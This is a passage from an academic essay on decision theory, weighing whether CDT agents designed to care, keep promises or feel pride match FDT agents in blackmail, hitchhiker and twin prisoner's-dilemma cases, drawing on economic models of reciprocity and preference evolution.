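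If h is at least L − p, Donald's pride leads him to refuse every blackmailer regardless of any of this. He refuses even one who is wrong one time in a hundred, at an average cost of $10,000 to avoid an average payment of 99 cents. He would also refuse a mugger who picks victims at random. Refusing such a mugger has no effect on how often muggers threaten him, so an FDT agent in his place would hand over her wallet.

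Pride looks a little better once we consider the blackmailer's own position. Suppose exposure would cost her L as well, and half of the people she meets are refusers. Then a fraction ε of those she takes for payers will refuse, and her expected gain from a demand is (1 − ε)p − εL. That is positive only when ε is below p / (L + p), which is exactly when refusal is the better policy for her victims. A blackmailer with a million dollars at stake would be foolish to demand $1 unless she hardly ever made mistakes. Donald has to worry about blackmailers with little to lose. If exposure costs the blackmailer only $1,000, she can profitably demand $1,000 with any error rate below one half, and for most of that range a proud victim does far worse than one who pays.

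All of this assumes that the blackmailer can detect Donald's pride, which might require Donald to have emotions that others can read.

### Whether the adjustments are ad hoc

So far Schwarz has had to give Twinky concern for her clone, the hitchhiker a dislike of breaking promises, and Donald a great deal of pride. The LessWrong reply to Schwarz objects that he makes ad hoc adjustments for each problem, and that a vengeful streak is not really a way of caring about others. Yudkowsky and Soares present FDT as avoiding this defect because their agent uses one rule throughout. They call relying on ad hoc precommitments inelegant, expensive and impractical.

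The agent's need for several desires does not seem to me a serious objection if it only makes the agent's utility function untidy. People value their friends, their word and their dignity, and CDT allows an agent to want more than one kind of thing.

The complaint has more force because the adjustments interfere with each other. Since care for Stormy gives Donald more reason to pay, it also raises the pride he needs. If his care weight is α, and his refusal would cost her B through exposure as well as the p she demanded, he refuses only if

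h ≥ (L − p) + α(B + p)

If the blackmailer demands $1,000 and each side stands to lose $1,000,000, the pride the agent needs to refuse rises from $999,000 at α = 0 to about $1.5 million at α = 0.5 and $2 million at α = 1. A designer can always add more pride, but she has to know how much care she has already given the agent and how large the threats will be.

### One attitude for every case

The best answer to the complaint is that a single adjustment may be enough. The designer could make the agent kind to people who are kind and hostile to people who are hostile. Such an agent would cooperate with a friendly twin, reward the driver and defy the blackmailer.

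Economists have tried to model this attitude formally. Rabin (1993), in *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics*, starts from evidence that people will sacrifice money both to help those who are kind to them and to punish those who are not. In the ultimatum game, for example, one player proposes how to divide a sum, and the other can accept the offer or reject it, which leaves both with nothing. Responders often reject low offers, though a selfish responder would accept even a penny.

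Rabin measures how kind someone is by what she gives the other player compared with what she could have given. He takes the outcomes open to her that are efficient, meaning that no other outcome open to her is better for one player without being worse for the other. Halfway between the best and the worst of these for the other player is the equitable payoff. Giving more than that is kind and giving less is unkind, and Rabin scales the result so that it lies between −1 and ½. Each player then maximises

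U = own payoff + K(1 + k)

where K is how kind she believes the other player is being to her, and k is how kind she is being in return. If K is positive she gains by being kind, and if it is negative she gains by being unkind. Rabin doesn't fix how many dollars a unit of kindness is worth, so let it be M dollars and multiply the second term by M.

In Yudkowsky and Soares's twin dilemma, a player who expects cooperation, and thinks her twin expects it from her, gains M/2 in fairness by cooperating and gives up $1,000, so she cooperates if M is above $2,000. However, mutual defection remains an equilibrium whatever M is, because each player then regards the other as unkind and is happy to be unkind in return. Reciprocity, like moderate care, therefore leaves CDT twins needing some assurance about each other.

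In the blackmail case, M must be very large for Donald to refuse. If he thinks Stormy expected him to pay, her demand counts as unkind, at −½, and refusing gains him M/2. Refusing also makes him give up L − p, so M must exceed $1,998,000 for a demand of $1,000. A designer could choose such a figure, but Rabin doesn't think people are like that. He expects fairness to matter less as the stakes rise, and guesses that most people who would turn down ten cents out of a dollar would accept $1 million out of $10 million. He quotes an example from Dawes and Thaler about farmers near Ithaca who leave vegetables on a roadside table and trust passers-by to pay, but attach the cash box to the table.

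Surprisingly, the hitchhiker keeps the money however large M is, provided the fare more than covers the driver's trouble. If the driver expects payment, rescuing the hitchhiker leaves both of them better off than driving on would. Rescue is then the driver's only efficient option, so by Rabin's measure her kindness in choosing it is exactly zero, and the hitchhiker owes her nothing. The hitchhiker would want to pay a driver who had gone out of her way expecting nothing in return, but Parfit's driver never picks up anyone she expects not to pay.

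A different measure of kindness might avoid this result. In *A theory of reciprocity*, Falk and Fischbacher measure kindness by the outcome as well as the intention behind it. They cite experiments in which people still reciprocated, though weakly, when intentions could play no part. On a view like theirs, the hitchhiker could be grateful for her life even though the driver saved it for money.

Levine (1998), in *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, has a simpler model, in which the care weight itself depends on the other player's character:

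α = (a + λb) / (1 + λ)

Here a is the agent's own altruism, b is what she believes the other player's altruism to be, and λ, between 0 and 1, is how much the other's character matters to her. Levine requires a and b to lie strictly between −1 and 1, with negative values for spite. α therefore lies in that range too, so nobody in his model ever pays the fare. He finds generosity that looks similar in a game where some players, at the last move, gave up $1.60 so that the other would get $5.60 more. That requires a weight of only 2/7, because the other player gains more than the giver loses.

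For Donald to refuse out of spite alone, α must be below −(L − p)/(B + p). With a demand of $1,000 and a loss of $1,000,000 on each side, this is −0.998. In one set of values that Levine fits to experiments, 20% of people are spiteful (a = −0.9), 52% are mildly so (−0.22) and 28% are altruistic (0.29), with λ = 0.45. With these values, even a spiteful victim facing an equally spiteful blackmailer would pay any demand up to about $52,600. These figures show how much hostility the case requires, but they don't predict how real victims behave, because Levine warns that a linear formula like his would be unsuitable for large stakes.

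A single agent of Levine's kind also cannot both cooperate with her twin and refuse the blackmailer. Twins have the same altruism, so b equals a, and the formula reduces to α = a. To cooperate, they must have a positive a. But if an agent's a is positive, her α cannot fall below −½, however spiteful her opponent is and however much that spite matters to her. She will therefore pay a small demand unless exposure would hurt the blackmailer about twice as much as it hurts her.

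| Case, with Yudkowsky and Soares's figures | Dollar value of kindness needed (Rabin) | Care weight needed (Levine) |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate with a twin who cooperates | Above $2,000 | Above 0.001 |
| Refuse a demand for $1,000 | Above $1,998,000 | Below −0.998 |
| Pay the driver | No amount is enough | At least 1, which the model excludes |
| Leave $1,000 in Newcomb's problem, both boxes full | No amount is enough | No weight is enough |

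The last row assumes that nobody benefits from the money the agent leaves behind, so she has no way to repay the predictor.

A designer need not keep to the limits that Levine set for describing people, and could give an agent a weight above 1 for anyone who has saved its life and below −1 for anyone who threatens it. But with a constant weight above 1, the hitchhiker would prefer to give the driver everything she owns. Valuing a promise works better than gratitude here because the promise is for a specific sum. Reciprocity therefore seems to answer the ad hoc complaint only in part. It can explain both caring for one's twin and defying a blackmailer, if the designer makes the agent hostile enough to people who threaten it, but the hitchhiker still needs to value keeping her word.

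### Nozick on symbolic utility and the payoff table

A designer might explain the value of both promises and pride by what acts mean to the agent. Robert Nozick developed this idea as symbolic utility in *The Nature of Rationality* (1993). When an act stands for something else, the agent may give the act some of the value she places on that thing, even if the act does nothing to bring it about. For example, keeping the driver's money might stand for being someone whose word is worthless, and paying Stormy might stand for a life of submission.

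Nozick's view of principles helps explain how an integrity term could be much larger than the sum at stake. In his 1991 lectures, he says that principles group actions together, so that a person treats the linked actions the same way. If one broken promise stands for all the promises she might break, she may mind it far more than losing $1,000.

Esmaeili and HajiAliAkbari (2021), in *Robert Nozick on Prisoner's Dilemma*, describe the three connections between acts and outcomes that he recognises: causal, evidential and symbolic. Nozick gives each a weight and adds them up to get what he calls the decision-value of an act:

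DV = W₁ × causal expected utility + W₂ × evidential expected utility + W₃ × symbolic utility

An agent who maximises this is not a CDT agent, because the agent gives some weight to evidence. Schwarz's designer would have to set W₂ to zero and keep the other two terms.

She could then try to do without the separate symbolic term by adding its value to the entries in the payoff table, as the integrity term does. Nozick objects that what an act symbolises depends on the alternatives, including those open to the other player. Staying silent in a prisoner's dilemma can express being a cooperative person because silence is the dominated option and because both prisoners do better if both choose it. The table entry for silence doesn't contain this information on its own. Adding symbolic value to the entries also risks circularity. If Twinky's utilities included enough symbolic value to make silence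 dominant, silence might lose the meaning that made it valuable, since that meaning depended partly on its being dominated.

I think the designer can escape the circle by using two tables. She starts with a table of material payoffs, uses it to work out what each act would mean, and then writes a second table with the agent's utilities. Rabin similarly derives the game his players care about from a purely material one. But he also shows that a second table of ordinary payoffs is sometimes not enough. In his example, two people want to spend an evening together, but one prefers opera and the other prefers boxing. If each expects the other to cooperate, a man whose partner goes to the boxing strictly prefers to join her. If he believes she went there to spite him, knowing he would be at the opera, he may strictly prefer the opera. He chooses between the same two pairs of actions in both cases,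 so a table that gives each pair a single number can't produce both preferences.

Schwarz can accept this, since an agent's utility function may cover anything she cares about, including what other people believed and intended. His designer has to describe outcomes in more detail. Donald's utility function needs separate entries for being ruined and for being ruined after defying someone who expected him to give in.

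## Whether agents who care do better by the selfish measure

Schwarz recommends his caring agent as successful. To check whether she is, we have to count the utility that guides her choices separately from the material payoff by which the designer judges her.

Economists who study the evolution of preferences keep the same two accounts, one of what agents maximise and one of what they earn. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, describe the method, which they credit to Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari (1992). Individuals maximise their own utility functions, whatever those are, but the types that earn the most spread. Evolution therefore selects the agents' preferences, as the designer would. Most game theory doesn't need the second account. Jamison (2011), in *Games with Synergistic Preferences*, notes that game theorists tend to assume they already have the players' final preferences,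 and rarely ask how these differ from what each player gets.

Schwarz's own preferred test for decision theories would not favour his caring agents. In the comments under his post, he suggests asking which theory gives better results across a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how the problems came about. He says selfish CDT agents generally do better than selfish FDT agents by that test. But if a caring agent and a selfish one face the same decision problem with the same beliefs, and both follow CDT, the selfish agent can expect at least as much money, because money is all she is trying to get. To favour the caring agent, we have to count how often each kind of agent ends up in good and bad situations. Schwarz accepts this measure for an engineer who wants the best results over an agent's lifetime, but FDT agents also look good by it.

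### How an agent can earn more by wanting something else

The same comparison shows that the caring agent cannot earn more than the selfish one if both meet the same people and those people treat them alike. Any material gain must come from her wants changing what other people do or whom she deals with.

A firm can make more profit by hiring a manager who doesn't care only about profit, even when kindness plays no part. Suppose two firms sell the same product, and each earns its own output multiplied by 12 minus their combined output. If both managers want only profit, each produces 4 and earns 4 × (12 − 8) = 16. Now one owner hires a manager who values each unit sold at 3 on top of the profit. If the rival knows this, he expects her to produce more and cuts his own output to 3. She produces 6, and her firm earns 18. Alger and Weibull mention a literature on such contracts, which Fershtman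 and Judd started in 1987.

The gain depends on the rival knowing what kind of manager he faces. If he took the new manager for an ordinary one and kept producing 4, she would produce 5.5 and earn only 13.75. The gain also depends on the rival's owner not copying the idea. If both firms hire managers who love selling, each produces 5 and earns 10, much less than the 16 each earned before.

### A conscience that other people can read

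Robert Frank used this mechanism to explain why people have a conscience. In *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (1987), he considers someone who blushes when she lies. The blush embarrasses her at the time, but a reputation for blushing helps her where people need to trust each other. Frank is interested in deals that require people to bind themselves to something they will later want to get out of, which is the hitchhiker's difficulty. As Jamison summarises the result, someone who is visibly prone to guilt can commit herself credibly.

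Prospect's *Virtue is a grace* recounts one of Frank's examples. Two friends think of opening a restaurant, where one will cook and the other will keep the books. The cook could overstate what the food costs, and the bookkeeper could falsify the accounts. Suppose two honest partners would earn $50,000 each and two cheats $20,000 each, while a cheat with an honest partner would earn $70,000 and leave the partner $10,000. These figures are mine, not Frank's, and they make the situation a prisoner's dilemma.

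If nobody can tell the honest from the dishonest, cheats earn more whatever the mix of people, and honesty dies out. If everyone can tell at no cost, honest people team up with each other and earn $50,000. Cheats can then deal only with each other, which pays badly, so dishonesty dies out, as Frank argues in *The Evolution of Defectors and Cooperators*.

Real populations contain both honest people and cheats. Frank's explanation is that people can check a partner's character, but only at a cost. If a reliable check costs $4,000, an honest person who checks ends up with $46,000. An honest person who doesn't check averages the same amount if 10% of people are cheats, since 0.9 × $50,000 + 0.1 × $10,000 = $46,000. When cheats are rarer than that, checking isn't worth the money, so honest people stop doing it and the cheats thrive. When cheats are more common, honest people check, and the cheats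 can only pair with each other. The proportion of cheats therefore stays near 10%.

Cheats also have a reason to imitate the signs of honesty, which makes checking more expensive. If the cost of checking rises to $8,000, cheats settle at around 20% of the population. If it rises above $30,000, an honest person who checks earns less than the $20,000 a cheat makes with another cheat, so honesty disappears. A conscience is therefore worth having only if its outward signs are hard to fake, like a blush.

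In this model, honest people end up no richer than cheats. They earn more while they are scarce, and their numbers grow until the advantage is gone. Both then earn about $46,000, far more than the $20,000 each would get if everyone cheated.

Parfit's hitchhiker can benefit from being trustworthy more easily than Frank's restaurateurs can. Her driver detects lies 99% of the time and pays nothing to do it, so she gets nearly the whole benefit if she keeps her promises.

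### Which situations reward care

Frank's honest partners profit from a conscience, which is closer to the hitchhiker's integrity than to Twinky's concern for her clone. In *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?*, Bester and Güth (1994) let preferences evolve according to the payoffs they bring, and found that the success of concern for others depends on whether the players' actions are strategic complements or substitutes. Actions are complements if one player's doing more makes it worthwhile for the other to do more, and substitutes if it makes it worthwhile for the other to do less.

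The two firms' outputs are substitutes. An example with complements is a joint project between two people, where each earns her own effort multiplied by (4 + the other's effort − her own effort). In both games, two selfish players each choose 4 and earn 16. The table shows what happens when one or both players have a care weight (α) of 0.6. All the figures are material payoffs, which exclude any pleasure a caring player takes in the other's success.

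| What a player earns | Joint project | Rival firms |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish, facing a selfish player | 16 | 16 |
| Caring, facing a selfish player who knows it | 18 | 10 |
| Selfish, facing a player she knows to be caring | 25 | 25 |
| Caring, facing a caring player, both knowing it | 40 | 17.8 |
| Caring, facing a selfish player who thinks her selfish | 14.6 | 14.6 |

In the joint project, a caring player earns more than a selfish one would, whether her partner is selfish or caring. She puts in 6 instead of 4. A selfish partner expects this and raises his own effort to 5, purely for his own benefit. She gains more from his extra effort than she loses by being generous. He gains even more than she does, but she still earns 18, where a selfish person would have earned 16. If her partner cares too, she earns 40, where a selfish person would have earned 25.

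A firm earns more with a selfish manager, whether its rival's manager is selfish or caring. When a caring manager faces a selfish one, she holds her output down to 2 and the rival expands to 5. Yet two firms with caring managers each earn 17.8, more than the 16 each would earn if both managers were selfish. So an owner choosing what her manager should want faces a prisoner's dilemma.

Being seen to care therefore has opposite effects in the two games. It raises the caring player's earnings from 14.6 to 18 in the joint project, but lowers them from 14.6 to 10 in the game between the firms. A competitor who cares is therefore better off hiding it, unlike Frank's blusher, who always gains when others can read her.

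### Equal concern across many games

A designer usually doesn't know which games her agent will play. *Selfishness vs Altruism vs Balance* (Dubey and Tauman, 2017) compares three types of player across a range of games. Selfish players value only their own reward, altruists value only the other player's, and balanced players value both equally, which is a care weight of 1. Both players in a game are of the same type and know it. Each game is equally likely to occur with the players' roles swapped.

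Balanced players can do best in this setting even if we count only each player's own reward. Two balanced players both want the highest total reward, so the actions that produce it are an equilibrium for them, because neither can raise the total by acting differently. Over many games, each player is in the better-paid role as often as in the worse-paid one, so on average each gets half of the highest total. No pair of players can average more than that, whatever they want. Selfish players average strictly less if at least one of the games has no selfish equilibrium that reaches the highest total.

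Suppose a coin toss picks one of two players, who may then give up $1 to hand the other $3. Selfish players never give, so they gain nothing, while balanced players always give and each gain $1 per round on average. If the coin picked the same player every time, that player would lose $1 each round and the other would gain $3, which is why Dubey and Tauman need the players to share the roles evenly.

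They also need the players to settle on the right equilibrium, and they say in a footnote that balanced players may have other equilibria with much lower payoffs. This causes trouble in their prisoner's dilemma, where the players may be of different types. Each player picks a selfish, an altruistic or a balanced program, and the programs then play knowing each other's type. Two cooperators lose $3 each and two defectors lose $5 each, while a lone defector loses $1 and the other player loses $12. A balanced program does best by matching the move it expects from the other program, since the two players lose $13 in total if only one defects but $10 if both do.

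| Program chosen | Meets selfish | Meets altruistic | Meets balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | −5 | −1 | −5 |
| Altruistic | −12 | −3 | −3 |
| Balanced | −5 | −3 | −3 or −5 |

Dubey and Tauman enter −3 where two balanced programs meet, because they say the programs reach the only equilibrium. But by their own account of what a balanced program does, mutual defection is an equilibrium too. If the programs cooperate, a balanced program is a very good choice, because it never does worse than the altruistic one, and once nobody chooses altruism it never does worse than the selfish one either. If they defect, the selfish program is the better choice, because it does as well as the balanced one against two of the three opponents and better against altruists. Someone choosing a balanced program therefore needs assurance that two such programs will cooperate, just as Schwarz's prisoners needed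 assurance when they cared about each other only moderately.

Moderate care can also leave people worse off than selfishness, as it did the mother and her son. *Comparative statics of altruism and spite* adds that in some symmetric games two players who resent each other earn more than two selfish ones. In symmetric games, more care raises the payoffs or leaves them unchanged if the players' strategies are stable, but can lower them if the strategies are unstable.

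The range of games does give a designer one reason to work on an agent's wants. She could program the agent to cooperate in prisoner's dilemmas, but she would need a separate instruction for every other kind of game, while a single utility function covers them all. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* adds a penalty for complexity to the evolutionary comparison and identifies conditions under which concern for others is stable.

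### When nobody can see what anyone else wants

So far the agents have known each other's preferences or been able to find them out. Suppose instead that preferences are private and agents meet at random. A caring agent and a selfish one then face the same mix of others, who treat both the same way. The selfish agent chooses whatever earns her the most against that mix, so the caring agent can at best earn as much.

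The last row of the table of two games shows how much a caring player can lose this way. In the joint project, her selfish partner mistakes her for another selfish player and puts in 4. She puts in 5.2 and earns 14.6, but would have earned 16 if she had been selfish.

Balanced players in Dubey and Tauman's dilemma can lose more than selfish ones. A balanced player who can't tell whom she is facing cooperates whenever she thinks the chance that her partner will cooperate is above 30%. If half the population is balanced and half is selfish, the balanced players may therefore all cooperate. Each then loses $7.50 on average, because half of her partners exploit her, while each selfish player loses only $3.

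Alger and Weibull report that Ok and Vega-Redondo (2001) and Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) found, in general models, that preferences for one's own material payoff prevail when individuals do not know each other's preferences and any two are equally likely to meet. This seems to me the most serious difficulty for Schwarz's claim about success. We can often tell something about other people's characters, but we also deal with many strangers we know almost nothing about.

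### Meeting one's own kind

Care or something like it can still survive if people don't meet at random. Alger and Weibull keep preferences private but let people meet their own type more often than they would by chance. They measure this by an index of assortativity, σ, which is the probability that a member of a very rare type meets another member of that type. When σ is 0, people meet at random, and when it is 1, they meet only their own type.

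Write π(x, y) for the material payoff from doing x when the other player does y. Suppose that nearly everyone does x, and a few newcomers do y. A newcomer meets another newcomer with probability σ and otherwise meets one of the majority, so her average payoff is

(1 − σ)π(y, x) + σπ(y, y)

The majority is safe if no y would make this larger than what they earn themselves. One way for them to be safe is to want the very thing that this formula adds up. Alger and Weibull therefore consider individuals with the utility function

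u(x, y) = (1 − κ)π(x, y) + κπ(x, x)

where κ, between 0 and 1, is the individual's degree of morality. The term π(x, x) is what she would get if the other player did the same as she does. With κ = 0 she is selfish, and with κ = 1 she does whatever would be best if everybody did it, as Kant recommended. Under some technical conditions, Alger and Weibull prove that the type with κ = σ is stable against any newcomers who behave differently. They also prove that a type is unstable if it always settles on one way of behaving and this is not a way in which people with κ = σ would behave.

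For Yudkowsky and Soares's twin dilemma, in which cooperating costs $1,000 and brings the other player $1,000,000, the formula gives these utilities:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| She cooperates | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000κ |
| She defects | 1,001,000 − 1,000,000κ | 1,000 |

Cooperation is better in both columns if κ is above 0.001, and the two options tie at exactly 0.001. Since the stable κ equals σ, cooperation can persist in the population if σ is at least 0.001, meaning that members of a rare type meet each other at least once in a thousand encounters. Biologists call this condition Hamilton's rule, under which altruism evolves if relatedness times the benefit to the recipient exceeds the cost to the giver. Here that means σ × $1,000,000 > $1,000.

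Many human relationships easily meet this condition. If each child takes its values from one parent or the other with equal probability, σ is ½ for full siblings and ¼ for half-siblings. Alger and Weibull also imagine business students who learn their ethics from a teacher. If forty students in each class of a hundred adopt the new ethics, and a graduate has an even chance of going into business with a classmate, σ is about 0.2.

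With Schwarz's prison sentences, silence requires a higher κ. Mutual silence is an equilibrium only if κ is at least 1/5, and mutual confession remains one until κ exceeds 5/9. The former students, whose σ is just under 0.2, would confess. Full siblings could both stay silent or both confess. If clones only ever dealt with clones, Twinky and her clone would have a κ of 1 and stay silent.

Brian Skyrms had already connected correlated encounters with decision theory in *Evolution of the Social Contract*, which Schwarz recommends. Skyrms argues that if cooperators meet each other often enough, cooperation can spread even though each individual would do better by defecting against any given partner. He calculates a strategy's expected payoff as an EDT agent would, weighting each possible payoff by the probability of the partner's strategy given one's own. Alger and Weibull's utility function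 likewise matches the expected payoff a selfish EDT agent would calculate if she thought the other player would copy her with probability κ and play y regardless with probability 1 − κ.

Correlation thus benefits cooperators whatever their reason for cooperating. Selfish agents who follow EDT would benefit as much as caring agents who follow CDT, and so would simple creatures who always cooperate. But correlation is not always enough to give cooperators an advantage. Biologists showed in 1992 that if individuals compete just as locally as they cooperate, the extra offspring of one cooperator tend to displace those of another, which can eliminate the advantage.

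Alger and Weibull's moral agents also differ from the ones Schwarz proposed to build. Schwarz's agent cares about what happens to the other player, while theirs cares about what would happen if both did the same. Alger and Weibull illustrate the difference with an example from Ariel Rubinstein. Two people gain only if they take different roles, in which case the one in the first role gets 2 and the other gets 1. A visitor arrives in a country where everybody takes the first role, so nobody earns anything. A selfish visitor takes the second role, which gives her 1 and her host 2, and a visitor with equal concern for both does the same. A visitor with κ = 1 does what would be best if both acted alike, which is to toss a coin. On average she gets ½ and her host gets 1, so both would have been better off if she had been selfish.

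Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen (2023) argue in *Homo Moralis and regular altruists II* that evolution doesn't favour this sort of morality over Schwarz's sort of care. They point to a loophole in Alger and Weibull's definition, by which a type is stable if it earns more than the newcomers in every equilibrium. Some games have no equilibrium of the kind the definition allows, so the type passes the test only because there are no equilibria in which it could fail. Akdeniz and colleagues try two ways of closing the loophole by letting players randomise. In the first, the moral type sometimes behaves differently from an altruist whose care weight equals σ, but whenever it does, altruists can invade and win. In the second, nobody can invade the moral type, but every equilibrium between two moral players is also an equilibrium between two such altruists.

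This helps Schwarz, since it suggests that ordinary care can do at least as well as the more unusual kind. But the amount of care that benefits an agent most still depends on whom the agent meets. Alger and Weibull expect the same person to be highly moral within her family, where σ is high, and quite selfish in the market, where it is low. If people can see which group a stranger belongs to, but not what she wants, the model predicts morality towards members of their own group and none towards outsiders. An agent like Schwarz's, who gives everybody the same fixed care weight, would be too generous with some people or too hard on others.

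### Observers and predictors

The philosophers' cases include both of these ways for care to benefit an agent. The twin dilemma has perfect correlation, and the driver and the blackmailer are observers. In each case, the benefit depends on how much more favourable an agent's circumstances are because of the kind of agent she is. Integrity benefits the hitchhiker even if the driver judges promises only slightly better than chance, but pride benefits Donald only if the blackmailer hardly ever misjudges him.

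The predictors in these cases know what the agent will do, whereas a prospective partner in Frank's model sees only a blush and has to guess what it means. The predictors also predict accurately without effort, and no cheat learns to fool them. A designer who thinks her agent will meet only people of ordinary insight should therefore expect a smaller benefit from care or integrity than the thought experiments suggest.

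An FDT agent also gains nothing from being a payer if the driver cannot tell payers from non-payers. But unlike a promise-keeper, she adjusts to this. Suppose the driver rescues everyone who promises, without checking. The rescue then doesn't depend on what the hitchhiker's decision procedure recommends in the city, so a selfish FDT agent keeps her $1,000, while a promise-keeper hands it over. Or suppose each agent plays the $1,000,000 dilemma against a stranger whose choice has no connection with her own. The FDT agent defects, while an agent with a care weight above 0.001 cooperates and gets $1,000 less than she would have by defecting. By the selfish measure, Schwarz's agent can match the FDT agent when others can read or resemble her, but otherwise her good character leaves her poorer.

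Her partner in that dilemma is $1,000,000 richer. If a designer built everyone in the population with a care weight above 0.001, each would earn $1,000,000 from every such encounter, without anyone needing to read or resemble anyone else. Yet each would earn $1,000 more if she alone were selfish. Whether caring makes an agent richer therefore depends partly on how many agents the designer is building. Dubey and Tauman's result is about players who all have the same preferences, and it suits someone who builds the whole population. Schwarz wanted to design a single successful agent "for a world like ours", where it would live among people whom somebody else designed.

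## The objection that new payoffs make a new problem

Schwarz's designer chooses what her agent will want. In the LessWrong reply to Schwarz, Heighn objects that someone trying to solve a decision problem can't do this, because the utility function is part of the problem and an agent with a different one faces a different problem. If Twinky cares about her clone's sentence as much as her own, the payoff table changes, and CDT gets the new problem right but still fails the original one. Heighn compares changing the utility function to defining the opening position in chess as a won position, which is not how IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

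The comparison also shows why Schwarz's designer may change what her agent values. Programmers may adjust how a chess program scores positions until it wins more games, because the rules of chess still determine who has won. The designer likewise judges the changed agent by its material payoff. She would be cheating if she changed the agent's values and then claimed to have shown what an agent with the old values should do.

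### What the cases stipulate

The texts support Heighn's account of the original problems. Schwarz stipulates that neither prisoner cares what happens to the other, and that each participant in his version of Newcomb's problem wants only to get as much money as possible. His blackmail case is less explicit. He says that exposing Stormy would hurt Donald more than paying her, but that comparison is incomplete if Donald would rather be ruined than submit. MacAskill takes a similar precaution in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. When he says that defecting is the right act in a prisoner's dilemma, he assumes that the other player would use the money poorly, which removes one reason an unselfish person might have to cooperate.

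The dollars in Yudkowsky and Soares's twin dilemma stand for utility, so the extra $1,000 for defecting already accounts for everything the agent cares about, including any concern for her twin. A care weight of 0.01 makes cooperation dominant only if we read the dollars as money, which changes the problem.

Yudkowsky had earlier tried to write a prisoner's dilemma that wouldn't tempt readers to add any care of their own. In *The True Prisoner's Dilemma*, he complains that the usual story about two criminals asks people to pretend to be completely selfish, which they can't do. In his version, four billion people are dying of a disease that only a certain substance can cure. To produce it, humanity must work with a paperclip maximizer from another dimension, an agent that cares only about the number of paperclips in its own universe and feels neither pleasure nor pain. The two will never meet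 again, and each has one chance to grab more of the substance, but doing so destroys some of it.

| | Maximizer cooperates | Maximizer defects |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity cooperates | 2 billion lives, 2 paperclips | 0 lives, 3 paperclips |
| Humanity defects | 3 billion lives, 0 paperclips | 1 billion lives, 1 paperclip |

Schwarz's method looks much less attractive here. Whatever the maximizer does, humanity gives up a billion lives by cooperating and the maximizer gains two paperclips. CDT therefore recommends cooperation only to people who think a paperclip is worth more than 500 million lives. Nobody would want to hold that view or build a negotiator for humanity who held it. The maximizer would need a much smaller change, since it would cooperate if it valued a human life at more than one two-billionth of a paperclip, but humanity didn't build it.

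Yudkowsky agrees with Schwarz about where human decency came from. He says people are born with a sense of fairness, honor and empathy because their ancestors adapted to repeated prisoner's dilemmas. He thinks these feelings make the problem harder to see, because someone who already finds mutual cooperation nice will look for arguments that it is rational. In a postscript, he says he thinks rational agents can sometimes cooperate in a one-shot dilemma, but he doesn't want readers to reach that conclusion by caring about the other player.

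### The utility function as an input

Heighn's objection has a formal basis. All three theories start from a utility function and a set of probabilities but disagree about which probabilities to use when evaluating an act. Yudkowsky and Soares quote the philosopher James Joyce, a leading defender of CDT, as saying that CDT and EDT share a core account of valuing and differ only in the epistemic perspective from which they evaluate acts. From the other side of the dispute, Heighn points out in *All of Heighn's Comments + Replies* that FDT doesn't value anything in itself.

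We can see this by calculating the value of Twinky's options under each theory. Suppose she thinks her clone is as likely to stay silent as to confess.

| Twinky's care weight | Silence, by CDT | Confession, by CDT | Silence, by EDT or FDT | Confession, by EDT or FDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0 | −5.5 | −2.5 | −1 | −5 |
| α = 1 | −6 | −10 | −2 | −10 |

Making the agent care equally about herself and her clone changes her utilities but not how each theory assigns probabilities. A CDT agent still thinks her clone is equally likely to stay silent or not, whichever option she considers. An EDT or FDT agent still expects the clone to do whatever she does. All of them now prefer silence, but the CDT agent values it at −6 and the others value it at −2. They differ for the same reason they previously disagreed about what to do.

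This kind of agreement is easy to produce, because all three theories will recommend an act if the agent values it enough for its own sake. In the smoking lesion, EDT advises against smoking because smoking is evidence of cancer. The lesion changes the chance of cancer by 98 percentage points, so this evidence can count against smoking by at most $980,000. A defender of EDT could therefore get an agent to smoke by making her value smoking at more than that. But nobody would accept this as an answer to the original problem, in which smoking is worth $1,000. Similarly, a selfish Twinky who follows FDT would confess if she disliked staying silent by more than the equivalent of four years in prison, but this wouldn't show that FDT had been wrong to recommend silence.

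So Heighn is right that no choice of utility function can show which theory evaluates acts correctly. If CDT gives Twinky bad advice in the original dilemma, designing an agent with a different utility function doesn't make that advice any better. But this doesn't show that the advice is bad. Saying that CDT "fails" the original problem assumes that silence was the right answer.

### Payoffs that already include every motive

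Game theorists have their own version of the rule that one must not change the payoffs. Lehtinen (2011), in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*, explains it using the economist Ken Binmore's distinction between modelling a game and analysing it. A modeller specifies what the players can do, what they know and what they want, and an analyst then works out what they will choose. All the players' motives, including any sympathy for each other, must go into the payoffs during modelling, so that nobody can add a new one during analysis. By this standard, Schwarz's designer is modelling a new game.

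FDT's defenders might welcome this rule but not Binmore's use of it. In *Why all the fuss?*, Binmore (2015) calls the analysis of the prisoner's dilemma trivial and the attempts to refute it fallacious. He thinks that once the payoffs include everything the players care about, nothing is left that could make a rational player cooperate.

Binmore supports this by treating payoffs as revealed preferences, meaning that a player's choices define what she prefers. Suppose two players, Adam and Eve, can each choose Dove (cooperate) or Hawk (defect). If Adam would choose Hawk knowing that Eve had chosen Dove, Binmore gives him a higher payoff for Hawk than for Dove in that case. He sets Adam's payoffs for the case where Eve has chosen Hawk in the same way. If Adam would choose Hawk in both cases, consistency requires him to choose it when he doesn't know what Eve has chosen. Binmore concludes that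 anyone who plays Dove can't have been in a prisoner's dilemma.

Lehtinen agrees that a rational player would choose Hawk, but denies that choices could define the payoffs. Adam chooses only between Hawk and Dove, never between the outcome where both play Dove and the outcome where both play Hawk, though he prefers one of these outcomes to the other. The philosopher Daniel Hausman gives an example from *Pride and Prejudice*: Darcy would rather Elizabeth accepted his proposal than refused it, but no choice of his could reveal this, because the answer is up to her. In *Taking the Prisoner's Dilemma seriously*, Hausman (2015) takes the utilities in a game to be total subjective comparative evaluations. They take account of everything that matters to the player, as Binmore wants, but they are states of mind that, together with beliefs, explain choices, and behaviour can't define them.

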